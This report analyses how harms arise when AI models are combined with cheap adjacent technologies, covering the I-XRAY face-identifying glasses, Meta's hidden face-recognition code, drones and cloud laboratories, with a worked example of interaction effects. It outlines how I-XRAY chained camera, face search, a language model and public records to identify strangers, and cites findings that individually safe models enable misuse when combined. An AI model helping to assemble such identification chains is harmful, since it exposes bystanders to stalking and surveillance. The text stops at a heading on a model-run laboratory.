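# Assessing harms that arise when AI models are combined with cheap, widely available technologies

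## What it means for a harm to come from a combination

Some of the harms people associate with artificial intelligence (AI) need more than an AI model. One example is identifying a stranger in the street. Glasses with a built-in camera take the stranger's picture. A face-search service finds other pictures of the same face on the web, a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) picks out a likely name from the pages around those pictures, and public records supply a home address and phone number. All four are publicly available, for sale or for free, and have ordinary uses. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined them in a project called I-XRAY. According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, they chose not to release it.

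A safety check on any one of the four could easily miss the problem. The glasses record what any camera would. The language model reads the web pages it is given. The public records contain addresses but don't link them to faces. The face-search service is the most worrying on its own, yet it returns a list of web pages rather than a name and home address. It is therefore hard to say which product is unsafe, and even harder to say who was responsible for noticing the problem.

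### Basic terms

A *component* is one technology in a combination, such as a model, a drone, a face-search service or a laboratory. An *adjacent technology* is a cheap or widely available component that people can use with the AI model. A *combined harm* is a harm that becomes likely only when someone uses two or more components together.

*Convergence* is the process by which separately developed technologies come into use as one system, though the term is used more loosely in the literature. The OECD chapter *Technology convergence* (2025) traces the term's popularity to the early 2000s, when it described the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technologies. The chapter distinguishes convergence as a product, such as a brain-computer interface, from convergence as a process, in which technologies advance each other's development or merge into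 a new field.

Face recognition has moved partway along both paths. Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024), in *I-XRAY*, date their kind of face search to 2017, language models to 2022 and the camera glasses to 2023. They add that a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked as well, which suggests that the combination became possible in 2022 and the glasses only made it less conspicuous. A finished product came closer in June 2026. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, relayed a WIRED investigation that found unreleased face-recognition code, called NameTag, in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. Meta said it was only exploring the technology. According to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), the app was on more than fifty million phones, and Meta removed the code on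 5 June, a day after the story appeared.

Whether technologies converge depends on more than engineering. For *Securing converged technologies*, a study for the UK government, Dwyer and Brough (2025) consulted 20 specialists, most of them in cyber security. The specialists gave geopolitics, markets and everyday habits as much weight as engineering. Six of them used the smartphone as an example. It required better chips and networks, but also social media, new ways of selling software, and a public willing to carry a phone everywhere.

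A technology is *dual-use* when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset and may also lower the barriers to a harmful experiment. People usually apply the label to one technology at a time, and many components are only weakly dual-use, such as an address directory, which is dual-use in roughly the way a kitchen knife is.

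*Uplift* means how much better people do at a task with a technology than without it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as a comparison between people who have an AI model and a relevant baseline, such as people with internet access but no AI. The choice of baseline matters a lot for combinations. A trial in which nobody has a laboratory measures what the model adds for people without one, and the answer may be different for people who can rent one. *Marginal risk*, which the report defines as the risk a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, can likewise change when those other technologies change.

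In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to cause a failure or misuse so that someone can prevent it. Red-teaming a single model is a *component test*, which assesses one technology with everything else unchanged. A *combined test* assesses two or more technologies working together. A common target is a *tool chain*, which is a model plus the software, services or machines it can call on.

A *horizon scan* comes earlier, often before there is anything to test. It is a structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* describes the British civil service's version, which covers threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. In Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, analysts watch several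 domains at once for weak signals. This is useful here because the next component may come from an unrelated industry.

### Three kinds of harm that look alike

Discussions of AI and other technologies often confuse harms that one component can cause alone, harms that grow as people add components, and harms that appear only when the components are combined. Assessors can tell these apart by asking whether the harm would still be likely if one component were removed.

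An image model that produces sexual pictures of a real person without their consent is harmful on its own, and testing the model alone can reveal the danger. If the user also has a large social media account, the pictures reach more people and the harm grows, perhaps a great deal, but it would exist without the account.

Identifying a stranger in the street is different. A photograph of a passer-by usually can't be linked to a name without face search, and face search needs a photograph. It is less clear whether the language model is necessary, because a patient person could read the web pages and find the name by hand. If the harm is one determined stalker identifying one person, the model only saves time, but if it is that anyone can be identified in the time it takes to glance at them, the model may be indispensable. The classification therefore depends on how one describes the harm, and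 people who disagree about whether a harm is "really" an AI harm sometimes differ only in how fast they assume it happens.

Harms also range from those that a combination increases to those that require it. What varies along this range is the *interaction effect*, the part of the combined change in risk that remains after subtracting the sum of the changes each component makes alone. In a pure combined harm, the interaction effect accounts for nearly all of the change.

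Existing risk models handle this quantity in different ways. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for tracking the risk of an AI system over time, writes that risk as approximately the sum of three shares, for datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms. It acknowledges that interactions may contribute, but absorbs them into the three shares and allows for external tools and interaction terms as later additions. This is convenient for allocating a risk budget, but it hides the number that matters most for a combined harm. The Federation of American Scientists instead uses a formula familiar from national security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Because the factors are multiplied, the total is close to zero if any one of them is, and raising two together adds more risk than the sum of the two separate increases. However, the factors are not technologies, and AI may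 raise all three at once, so the formula does not show which component is responsible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists interdependencies across components among the central challenges for a kind of modelling it describes as still nascent.

The size of a harm does not determine whether it comes from a combination. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reviews definitions of systemic risk, some based on simple aggregation and others that emphasize complex interactions with partly unpredictable results. One of its categories is the failure of a single model on which hundreds of applications depend. Such a failure could do enormous harm, but it would not be a combined harm because the fault lies in one widely used component.

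### Drones, face recognition and cloud laboratories

Three cases recur in the literature, and each pairs AI with a different sort of adjacent technology.

With drones, the adjacent technology is the small consumer aircraft, and AI can supply some of the perception, planning or programming that once required a skilled person. *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), noted that individuals and non-state groups could already buy small robotic systems ready-made or build them from inexpensive civilian parts. Large military drones remained much harder to get, so the low price of small ones mattered mainly because it changed who could try to cause harm.

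With face recognition, the adjacent technologies are the camera and the face-search service. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that the model of glasses the students used costs a few hundred dollars. A phone can also take the picture, so access to the search service probably matters more than the price of the glasses.

A *cloud laboratory* is an automated laboratory whose customers order and control experiments remotely through software. The AI component may be a language model that helps plan the work, or a *biological design tool*, a specialised model that predicts or designs biological molecules. Renting by the experiment can replace owning a building and equipment and employing some trained staff, so access depends largely on the price and the provider's checks on customers. In 2019, Brockmann and colleagues reported that these services required customers to have a formal affiliation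 with a company or university.

In each case, an assessment of the AI model can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because the adjacent technology can become cheaper or a supplier can relax its checks.

### Earlier work on convergence

Arms-control researchers were studying this problem well before language models came into wide use. Technical, academic and policy experts have met every two years since 2014 at the Spiez Convergence conferences in Switzerland to review how advances in different sciences affect arms control. The fullest early treatment is *Bio Plus X*, announced in SIPRI's *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019).

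Brockmann and colleagues treated convergence as a spectrum, in which technologies move closer together to different degrees and may never merge. They examined biology combined with additive manufacturing (3D printing), then with AI, then with robotics, and compared the results. Their evidence came from published work, interviews with officials and technical experts, a conference session and three commissioned papers. They did not test any combination, so their findings are informed judgement rather than measurement. They also mostly considered technologies in pairs, which does not fully fit cloud laboratories. These laboratories can combine biology, robotics and AI, because their robots produce large amounts of biological data that AI can analyse.

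The study found the same worries in all three pairings. Automation could make some steps towards a biological weapon easier, and more people could gain access to new means of delivery. Digital data and equipment were vulnerable to theft and tampering. Governments had limited control because private firms did most of the development and much of the technology was transferred as files. But the team repeatedly warned against exaggeration. Automation applied to only some of the necessary steps, the need for expertise to exploit it was still a barrier for most actors, and the team knew of no case of anyone using a drone to spread a weaponised biological agent.

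That caution rests on two ideas that later research often uses. A *bottleneck* is a necessary step that still fails most of the time, which limits the whole process however easy the other steps become. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, and it is a frequent cause of bottlenecks in laboratory work. The judgement about expertise is probably the most dated part of the 2019 study, since it predates general-purpose models that can answer a specialist's questions in plain language. Only later evidence can show whether those models have removed the expertise barrier.

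The conclusion about governance has held up better. Brockmann and colleagues found that treaties and other instruments interact with one another much less than the technologies they cover do. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 states to limit missile and drone exports, listed large drones but not small commercial ones, which were controlled only if an exporter had reason to suspect a weapons purpose. Export-control groups had overlapping lists but resisted discussing them jointly, mainly because their memberships differed. Reviewers under the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention had looked at both drones and cloud laboratories but produced no concrete new guidance on either. The team proposed national "Biology Plus X" working groups spanning several ministries, and a scientific advisory board for the convention.

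The OECD chapter describes the opposite problem, in which rules overlap. When AI, automation and synthetic biology (the engineering of living systems) are combined, separate sets of rules for research, the use of AI and the safety of the final product apply at once. Like a gap between rules, this overlap can leave each authority examining only its own part of the combination.

Later policy work made AI the main focus. Eleonore Pauwels, who had written one of the SIPRI background papers, proposed a United Nations observatory to anticipate what happens when AI is combined with other dual-use technologies (Pauwels, in *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*). Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* argues that policy thinkers have traditionally examined technologies in isolation and assumed that threats in different areas interact little. This criticism is close to the SIPRI finding, but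 it applies to analysts as well as treaties.

### Limits of the subject

This report covers existing AI models and adjacent technologies that people can already buy or hire. It excludes the insect-sized drones and nanorobots that *Bio Plus X* describes as experimental or distant prospects. It also excludes scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, which raise different questions about evidence.

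On the human side, harm from a combination covers both deliberate misuse and careless use. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as intentionally causing harm with something such as an AI system, and a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Careless use fits neither definition, because nobody means any harm and every component works as its maker intended, but nobody has examined the components together. A specialist whom Dwyer and Brough interviewed expected unforeseen problems of this kind from AI assistants in office software, because companies had rushed the integration and tested it too little.

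## Why separate tests can miss a combined risk or exaggerate it

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers studied dangerous combinations of acceptable parts long before anyone tested a language model. Much of the theory goes back to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where over half the reactor core melted. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a new safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. When all four interacted, the plant's readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

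Perrow called this a system accident. He also called it "normal" because he thought some systems were bound to have such accidents, however rarely. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, with little slack to stop a disturbance from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when one fails, people can usually tell which part gave way. A university is complicated but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complicated and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign such systems if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once.

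Perrow's accidents still start with something breaking. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) includes accidents in which nothing breaks. One of its main examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its descent. When the landing legs unfolded, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software interpreted it that way and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so making either one more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

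Leveson concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property". An engineer can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, because reliability only means meeting a specification under given conditions, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. She applies the same reasoning to organisations. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge and 193 people died, separate groups had planned the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each had made sensible decisions with the information it had, but none knew how its decisions affected the others.

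Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accepted Perrow's two features but found him too pessimistic about what could be done, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Backups add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling, and they don't need to foresee every cause of an accident. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink.

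Leveson's diagnosis applies to combined harms better than her remedies do, because the remedies assume that somebody is in charge of the design. The only person who designs the combination of a language model, a camera and a face-search service is the user who puts them together, and that user may want the harm. A malicious user can also search for a harmful combination of conditions, which in an accident would arise only by chance.

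### The same argument applied to AI

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares how AI companies and traditional safety engineers assess risk. AI companies mostly assess what a model can do and pay little attention to where people will use it. Traditional safety engineers assess a product in its setting. The same humanoid robot, for example, needs different safeguards in a care home and in a factory. Some car-industry standards allow engineers to analyse a part "out of context", but in the team's experience this is hard even for an electric motor. A vehicle may have one, two or three motors in different positions, so the analysis must cover every arrangement, and a general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

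Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a fraudulent email may look exactly like an ordinary one, with the malicious part in an attachment or web page that the model never sees. A model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails. They accept that this argument doesn't apply to material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

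*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this point. Its method starts with a set of capabilities and rules for combining them, then adds everything the rules allow until nothing new appears. Suppose one rule is that *u* and *v* together give *f*, which is forbidden. Someone with only *u* or only *v* cannot reach *f*, but someone with both can. This cannot happen if every rule requires only one capability, because anything reachable from both capabilities is then reachable from one of them alone.

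Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about the effect for decades. The more informative result may be that 42.6% of the multi-tool task records examined from public benchmarks contained a step with joint prerequisites. Such steps are evidently common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. The method also requires the rules for combining capabilities in advance, which an assessor may not have for a new combination. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already found in experiments that models judged safe individually enabled more misuse when combined.

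### A worked example

Spera's basic model treats a capability as either present or absent. Attempts at most real tasks succeed only some of the time, so the size of the risk matters as well as whether it exists.

Take an abstract task with three steps, all of them necessary, and assume that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The steps succeed with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The whole task succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, or 0.9% of the time. Technology A raises the first step to 0.9, and technology B raises the second step to 0.9. An assessor will approve anything that leaves the whole task below a limit of 10%. Writing R for the chance that the whole task succeeds:

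- R(0), with neither technology, is 0.9%.
- R(A) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.1%.
- R(B) = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%.
- R(AB) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%.

Each technology passes alone, and the pair exceeds the limit more than sevenfold. The interaction effect is

R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(0) = 72.9 − 8.1 − 8.1 + 0.9 = 57.6 percentage points.

The formula adds R(0) back because R(A) and R(B) each include the original 0.9%, so subtracting both removes it twice. Together, A and B raise the risk by 72 percentage points. Each alone would raise it by 7.2 points, which leaves 57.6 points, or four-fifths of the rise, that neither separate test would show.

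*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the same formula for medical trials that test two treatments at once. The four groups in such a trial receive both treatments, only the first, only the second, or neither. A combined test of two technologies needs the same four conditions, because comparing only "both" with "neither" would show the 72-point difference but not how much of it came from each technology and how much from combining them. The test also needs to be large, since Walter and Belo note that factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions.

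A and B don't affect each other, despite the 57.6 points. A makes success nine times as likely whether or not B is present, and B does the same whether or not A is present. Together they make success 81 times as likely, which raises it from 0.9% to 72.9%. Anyone who knew to multiply these factors could have predicted the result from the two separate tests, provided they also knew that B existed and acted on a different step. The measurements in those tests were correct, but the assessor was wrong to compare each one with the limit separately.

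Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on the scale. Walter and Belo's version for ratios is R(AB) × R(0) divided by R(A) × R(B). Here it equals 1, which means no interaction. On a third scale, odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the figure is about 3.1, which again counts as an interaction. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, sensibly recommends multiplying when causes act in successive stages and using differences in absolute rates for public-health purposes. An assessor can likewise use ratios to predict what a pair will do and percentage points to decide whether the result is acceptable.

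### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

In true synergy, A's own effect depends on B. Suppose A does nothing for the first step unless B is present, perhaps because A needs something that B produces. A test of A alone would then show no effect. Multiplying the separate results gives a prediction of 8.1% for the pair, which is within the limit, but the real figure is still 72.9%. Only a combined test, or a good understanding of how A works, would reveal the problem.

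The opposite happens when A and B both help with the first step and neither helps with the second. Even if together they made the first step certain, the whole task would succeed only 9% of the time. The second technology adds almost nothing because it does a job the first already does.

Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also give the wrong answer when the same people tend to succeed or fail at several of them. Suppose one person in ten has the skill to complete both of the first two steps, and everyone else fails at both. Each of those steps still succeeds 10% of the time, but the whole task succeeds 9% of the time instead of 0.9%. Neither A nor B alone changes that rate, because the people it gets through one step still fail at the other. If each technology gets eight in nine of the unskilled through its own step, independently of the other, the two together raise success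 to 73%.

| Case | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction in points | Actual result divided by result from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, independent | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 72.9% | 57.6 | 1 |
| A works only with B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 72.9% | 64.8 | 9 |
| A and B help the same step | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 9.0% | −6.3 | 0.12 |
| The same people succeed at both steps | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 73.0% | 64.0 | 8.1 |

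The interaction in points is similar in three of the four cases, so it cannot show whether A and B depend on each other. The ratio separates ordinary multiplication from true synergy, but it is nearly the same for synergy as for unevenly distributed skill. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* distinguishes statistical interaction, which depends on the model the analyst chooses, from biological interaction, in which two causes depend on each other to produce or prevent an effect. The reporting guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that whether effects add or multiply does not indicate a particular biological mechanism.

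In the skill example, the test results would depend on which testers were recruited. Skilled testers would gain nothing from the technologies, separately or together, while unskilled testers would gain a great deal, but only from using both together.

One way to handle these problems is to model the entire path to a harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this, mostly for cyberattacks, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper for the research organisation SaferAI. They estimate how many people attempt an attack, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts supply ranges instead of single figures, and a simulation combines them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues favour this approach partly because a capability below the level of concern by itself may exceed it when assessed together with another. They also warn that, in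 numerical safety arguments, simple methods of combining confidence often assume the separate arguments are independent.

### How a bottleneck changes the result

If the third step in the first version of the example has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9, the whole task succeeds 0.01% of the time with neither technology, 0.09% with A or B alone, and 0.81% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01) with both. Even with both, the task succeeds less often than it did in the original example with neither (0.9%). The whole task can't succeed more often than its least likely step, so improving the first two steps could never raise its success rate above 1%.

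A component test can badly overstate the danger here. If testers measure only the first step, they will correctly report that A raises its success rate from 10% to 90%. They could also say that A and B together make the whole task 81 times as likely to succeed, even though its chance of success is still under 1%.

Perrow found that industrial disasters can also depend on a combination of conditions. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures, yet hundreds of chemical plants with similar potential for disaster had run for decades without another Bhopal. A catastrophe also needed the right wind, people living nearby in houses that let the gas in, and no warning. The US government later counted 17 US releases over 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential but lacked the other conditions. Perrow adds that investigators who find conditions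 A and B after an accident tend to blame them without checking plants that had both and no accident, so they can easily miss a third condition that was also necessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied similar reasoning to biological weapons. They argued that the relevant information was already on the internet, that the practical steps were the hard part, and that testing how well people find information could not show whether AI helped with those steps. Trials have since examined the gap between written tests and laboratory work.

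A bottleneck protects less than it seems to if people can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.81% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 56% chance of at least one success, and cheap technology makes repeated attempts more affordable. However, attempts are often not independent, because someone who fails for lack of a skill will probably fail again unless they learn it through practice.

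The bottleneck may also disappear. If a third technology, C, raised the last step from 0.01 to 0.9 when A and B were already in use, the risk would jump from 0.81% to 72.9%. If C had arrived before the other two, the risk would have risen only from 0.01% to 0.9%. Anyone who grants an approval that relies on a bottleneck should therefore record which step it is, and someone should keep monitoring that step, which may lie outside the AI model.

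Analysts identify bottlenecks differently. Murray and colleagues prefer to identify them by the likelihood of success, and contrast this with an analysis of cyberattacks in which Rodriguez and colleagues counted any step needing at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The second definition can include a step that nearly always works but takes a lot of resources, which will matter more to a lone attacker than to a government.

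### Why component tests are still needed

Despite the systems argument, there is still good reason to test components, because a developer can change its own model but cannot redesign someone else's drone or set the rules of an independent laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing and training models has some use but is too narrow. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

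In the original example, removing A from the pair reduces the risk from 72.9% to 8.1%, even though A alone looked acceptable. Removing B would reduce it by the same amount, which is partly why legal responsibility for a combination is so hard to divide. A strong interaction makes controlling one component more valuable. Smoking and asbestos, for example, together cause more lung cancer than their separate effects would suggest, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* notes that reducing either one also reduces the risk attributable to the other.

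There are also too many combinations to test, since twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Component tests can narrow the list if testers report how much a technology changes a particular step, not just whether it passed. Assessors can then look for other technologies that act on the remaining steps, and run combined tests only on groups where multiplying the separate effects gives a worrying figure or where they have reason to suspect synergy. Component tests would still miss a technology that does nothing without its partner, so assessors can't rely on test scores alone to choose which combinations to test.

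Leveson's hazard analysis looks for unsafe actions by each part of a system that controls another part. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to advanced AI. One resulting requirement is that safeguards must always match the actual capabilities of the model in use, and the system must detect any mismatch. This is harder when another company's product adds capabilities, because the model's developer may never see the model and product used together.

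### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Developers can also reply that a component deserves blame only for what it adds to the tools people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea, called marginal risk, into a six-part framework for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

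Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because open models could be adapted to depict a specific person and good defences were scarce. Both judgements concern the models of early 2024. For software flaws, the researchers also assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

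In the worked example, the marginal risk of A depends on what else is available. A adds 7.2 points if B does not exist, 64.8 if people already have B, and nothing if they already have another tool that does exactly what A does. The marginal-risk reply is strongest in this last case. But B makes A far more dangerous, and an assessor who looks only for equivalents to A will miss it, so a fair baseline has to include both equivalents and technologies like B.

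The order of release matters too. Under a rule that no product may add more than 10 points, whichever of A and B came first would pass and the other would fail, although the two are equally powerful. If each new product's baseline includes all the earlier ones, ten products that each add five points would all pass, even though together they would add 50. Murray and colleagues avoid this drift by comparing against attackers who make little or no use of AI, but that comparison doesn't show whether one more release matters.

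*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might do the calculation for an AI assistant. The developer first estimates the risk without the assistant, based on how long a harmful project would take and how long novices would be willing to spend on it. It then estimates the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place, and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

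According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm could follow, partly because users can later modify an open model. The paper recommends setting explicit triggers for a new evaluation. For combined harms, those triggers would need to cover changes in adjacent technologies as well as in the model.

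## Demonstrations of face-identifying glasses and a model-run laboratory

The worked example used invented probabilities, and for most real combinations nobody has measured the equivalent figures. The best evidence is often a demonstration, in which someone puts the components together and shows them working. One success shows that a combination can work, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the builders may just have run out of time or skill.

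One success is weak evidence of reliability, however. If a system works 5% of the time and its builders try it 30 times, they have about a 79% chance of at least one success to film. People who see only the film can't tell this system from one that works every time. Even if the builders succeeded on their only attempt, a 95% confidence bound would allow a true success rate as low as 5%. Viewers also don't learn how often other people would use the system, how much harm each use would do, or whether someone less skilled could build it. Nobody can calculate an interaction effect unless the builders also try the system with a component missing.

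### What I-XRAY showed

Nguyen and Ardayfio built I-XRAY without special equipment. They were undergraduates who had founded Harvard's virtual reality club, so they already had a pair of camera glasses, and their earlier projects included an electric skateboard and a robotic tentacle. Henkel and Kremer report in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* that the coding took four days. This suggests that many competent programmers could have built the system in 2024. The four-day figure is less informative about people who can't program, and it doesn't include the time the two had already spent learning to build things.

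The system returned a person's name, phone number and home address, and information about family members, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*. In the students' video, Ardayfio greets a woman at a Harvard train station by name and suggests that they met through a local foundation. She smiles, agrees and stands up, although they are strangers. The scene shows that a few correct details can persuade someone to trust a stranger, a danger that is easy to miss in a list of the system's components. This kind of demonstration can also intrude on people's privacy, as this one did when the students tried the system on some people who didn't know about it.

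The language model did a job that a patient person could do by hand. Henkel and Kremer describe the system without mentioning the model, but they note reports that people had used the same face-search service to stalk women and girls. The model probably made the search fast enough to use during a chance meeting, but the students did not compare the system with and without it, so the time it saved is unknown.

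The published accounts also don't include an error rate, the number of people the students tried the system on, or the number it failed to identify. Even a low error rate would matter because a wearer sees so many faces. If a system gave the wrong name for 1% of the people it scanned, a wearer who scanned 1,000 people in a day would get ten wrong names, and a stalker or vigilante might act on one of them. If the people it failed to identify were mostly those with few pictures online, the danger would be high for some groups and low for others, and an average would hide the difference.

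Nguyen and Ardayfio spent a month deciding whether to post the video, much longer than they spent on the code. They kept the code private, did not sell the system, and published a guide to opting out of face-search services and similar databases. Ardayfio defended the video by arguing that potential abusers were far fewer than the tens of millions of people who now knew such tools existed. Comparing the sizes of these groups doesn't show whether the video prevented more harm than it enabled, because one stalker can do a great deal of damage and someone who watches the video may never opt out.

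The opt-out guide was a sensible way to remove one necessary component for one person at a time. Privacy experts doubted that anyone could disappear completely from face-search results. The students insisted that it was possible but, according to Henkel and Kremer, conceded that other search engines might appear without an opt-out. Nguyen hoped the government would change its policy on public databases, which would protect people who had never heard of the guide.

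Keeping the code private was probably the right decision, but it prevented outsiders from running the system to find its error rate. The demonstration therefore showed little more than that the combination could work.

### Face recognition in commercial glasses

Meta stopped using face recognition across its platforms in 2021, citing growing concerns about the technology. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, possibly that year (*Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses*, 2026). The following month, three US senators wrote to Meta and quoted an internal memo that recommended a launch "during a dynamic political environment", when the company's likely critics would be busy with other concerns (Office of Senator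 Markey, 2026).

The senators acknowledged that face recognition might help blind and visually impaired people. They asked Meta how it would get consent from bystanders, whether it measured error rates for different demographic groups, and whether it would share data with the police or immigration authorities. Error rates are among the figures missing for I-XRAY, but it is more reasonable to ask Meta for them because it has the money and staff for a large test.

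In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, Buchodi (2026) took the face-recognition code found in Meta's phone app that June and ran it on a test photograph. The software detected the face, searched for a match and could notify the user that it had recognised someone. Buchodi noted that this required starting the process directly, that the feature didn't appear on an ordinary account, and that nothing in the test showed Meta identifying passers-by. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, confirmed that the code was present by analysing it without running it. After Meta removed the code, the company would not tell WIRED whether the feature would return, according to EFF.

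It is also unclear whether the feature would have identified strangers. EFF describes it that way, but Buchodi tested it with a list of faces stored on the phone and did not see Meta send any identities to that list. The feature would mostly help people who are bad at remembering faces if the list contained the wearer's friends, but a list drawn from Facebook and Instagram profiles would make it much more like I-XRAY, without the need for a separate face-search service. The senators had asked Meta in March which kind of matching it intended.

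Buyers of a ready-made product would not have to assemble anything, which would remove even the small barrier of the students' four days of coding. But one company would control the whole design and could test the components together before selling them, so Leveson's remedies would fit such a product much better than they fit I-XRAY.

The US government has considered building its own version. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had requested $7.5 million for immigration-enforcement technology, including data systems, analytic tools and glasses that would identify people in the street. The department planned an "operational prototype" in the 2027 financial year, according to the budget document quoted by Biometric Update. It said that it had not yet committed any federal funds to smart glasses, according to Latin Times. In May 2026, a group of senators demanded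 that the department abandon the proposal (Office of Senator Merkley, *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*).

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of the department, had already worn Meta's glasses during operations in at least six states, Fortune reported. In August, an official memo told them not to wear the glasses at work (Bell, 2026, *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns*). Neither report is evidence that agents used the glasses to identify people. In a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a coalition of civil-rights groups warned that if Meta added face recognition, immigration agents could use it to monitor peaceful protesters and critics of the government, and that it would endanger LGBTQ+ people.

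The same distinction applies to misuse by private individuals. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) describes men who used the glasses to film women without their consent while harassing them. This required a camera and perhaps a social media account, but not face search or a language model. It is still relevant to assessing the combined technologies because it shows that some owners already misuse the camera.

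Meta's recent countermeasures also mostly address filming. According to Yildirim, Instagram said in July that it would ban users who post videos of themselves harassing or pranking people with the glasses. In August, Meta said the glasses would no longer record if the wearer covered the light that warns bystanders. These steps may reduce covert filming, but they would do little to prevent identification from an ordinary phone picture.

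Other responses concern what Meta did before release. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that two families in Illinois and California sued the company in September over the unreleased face-recognition software, so courts may consider the software before any customer has used it. On 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into the glasses more generally. The senators said Meta had identified risks to bystanders before the first model went on sale in 2021, and asked whether the company had carried out safety testing and a detailed human-rights review.

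### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

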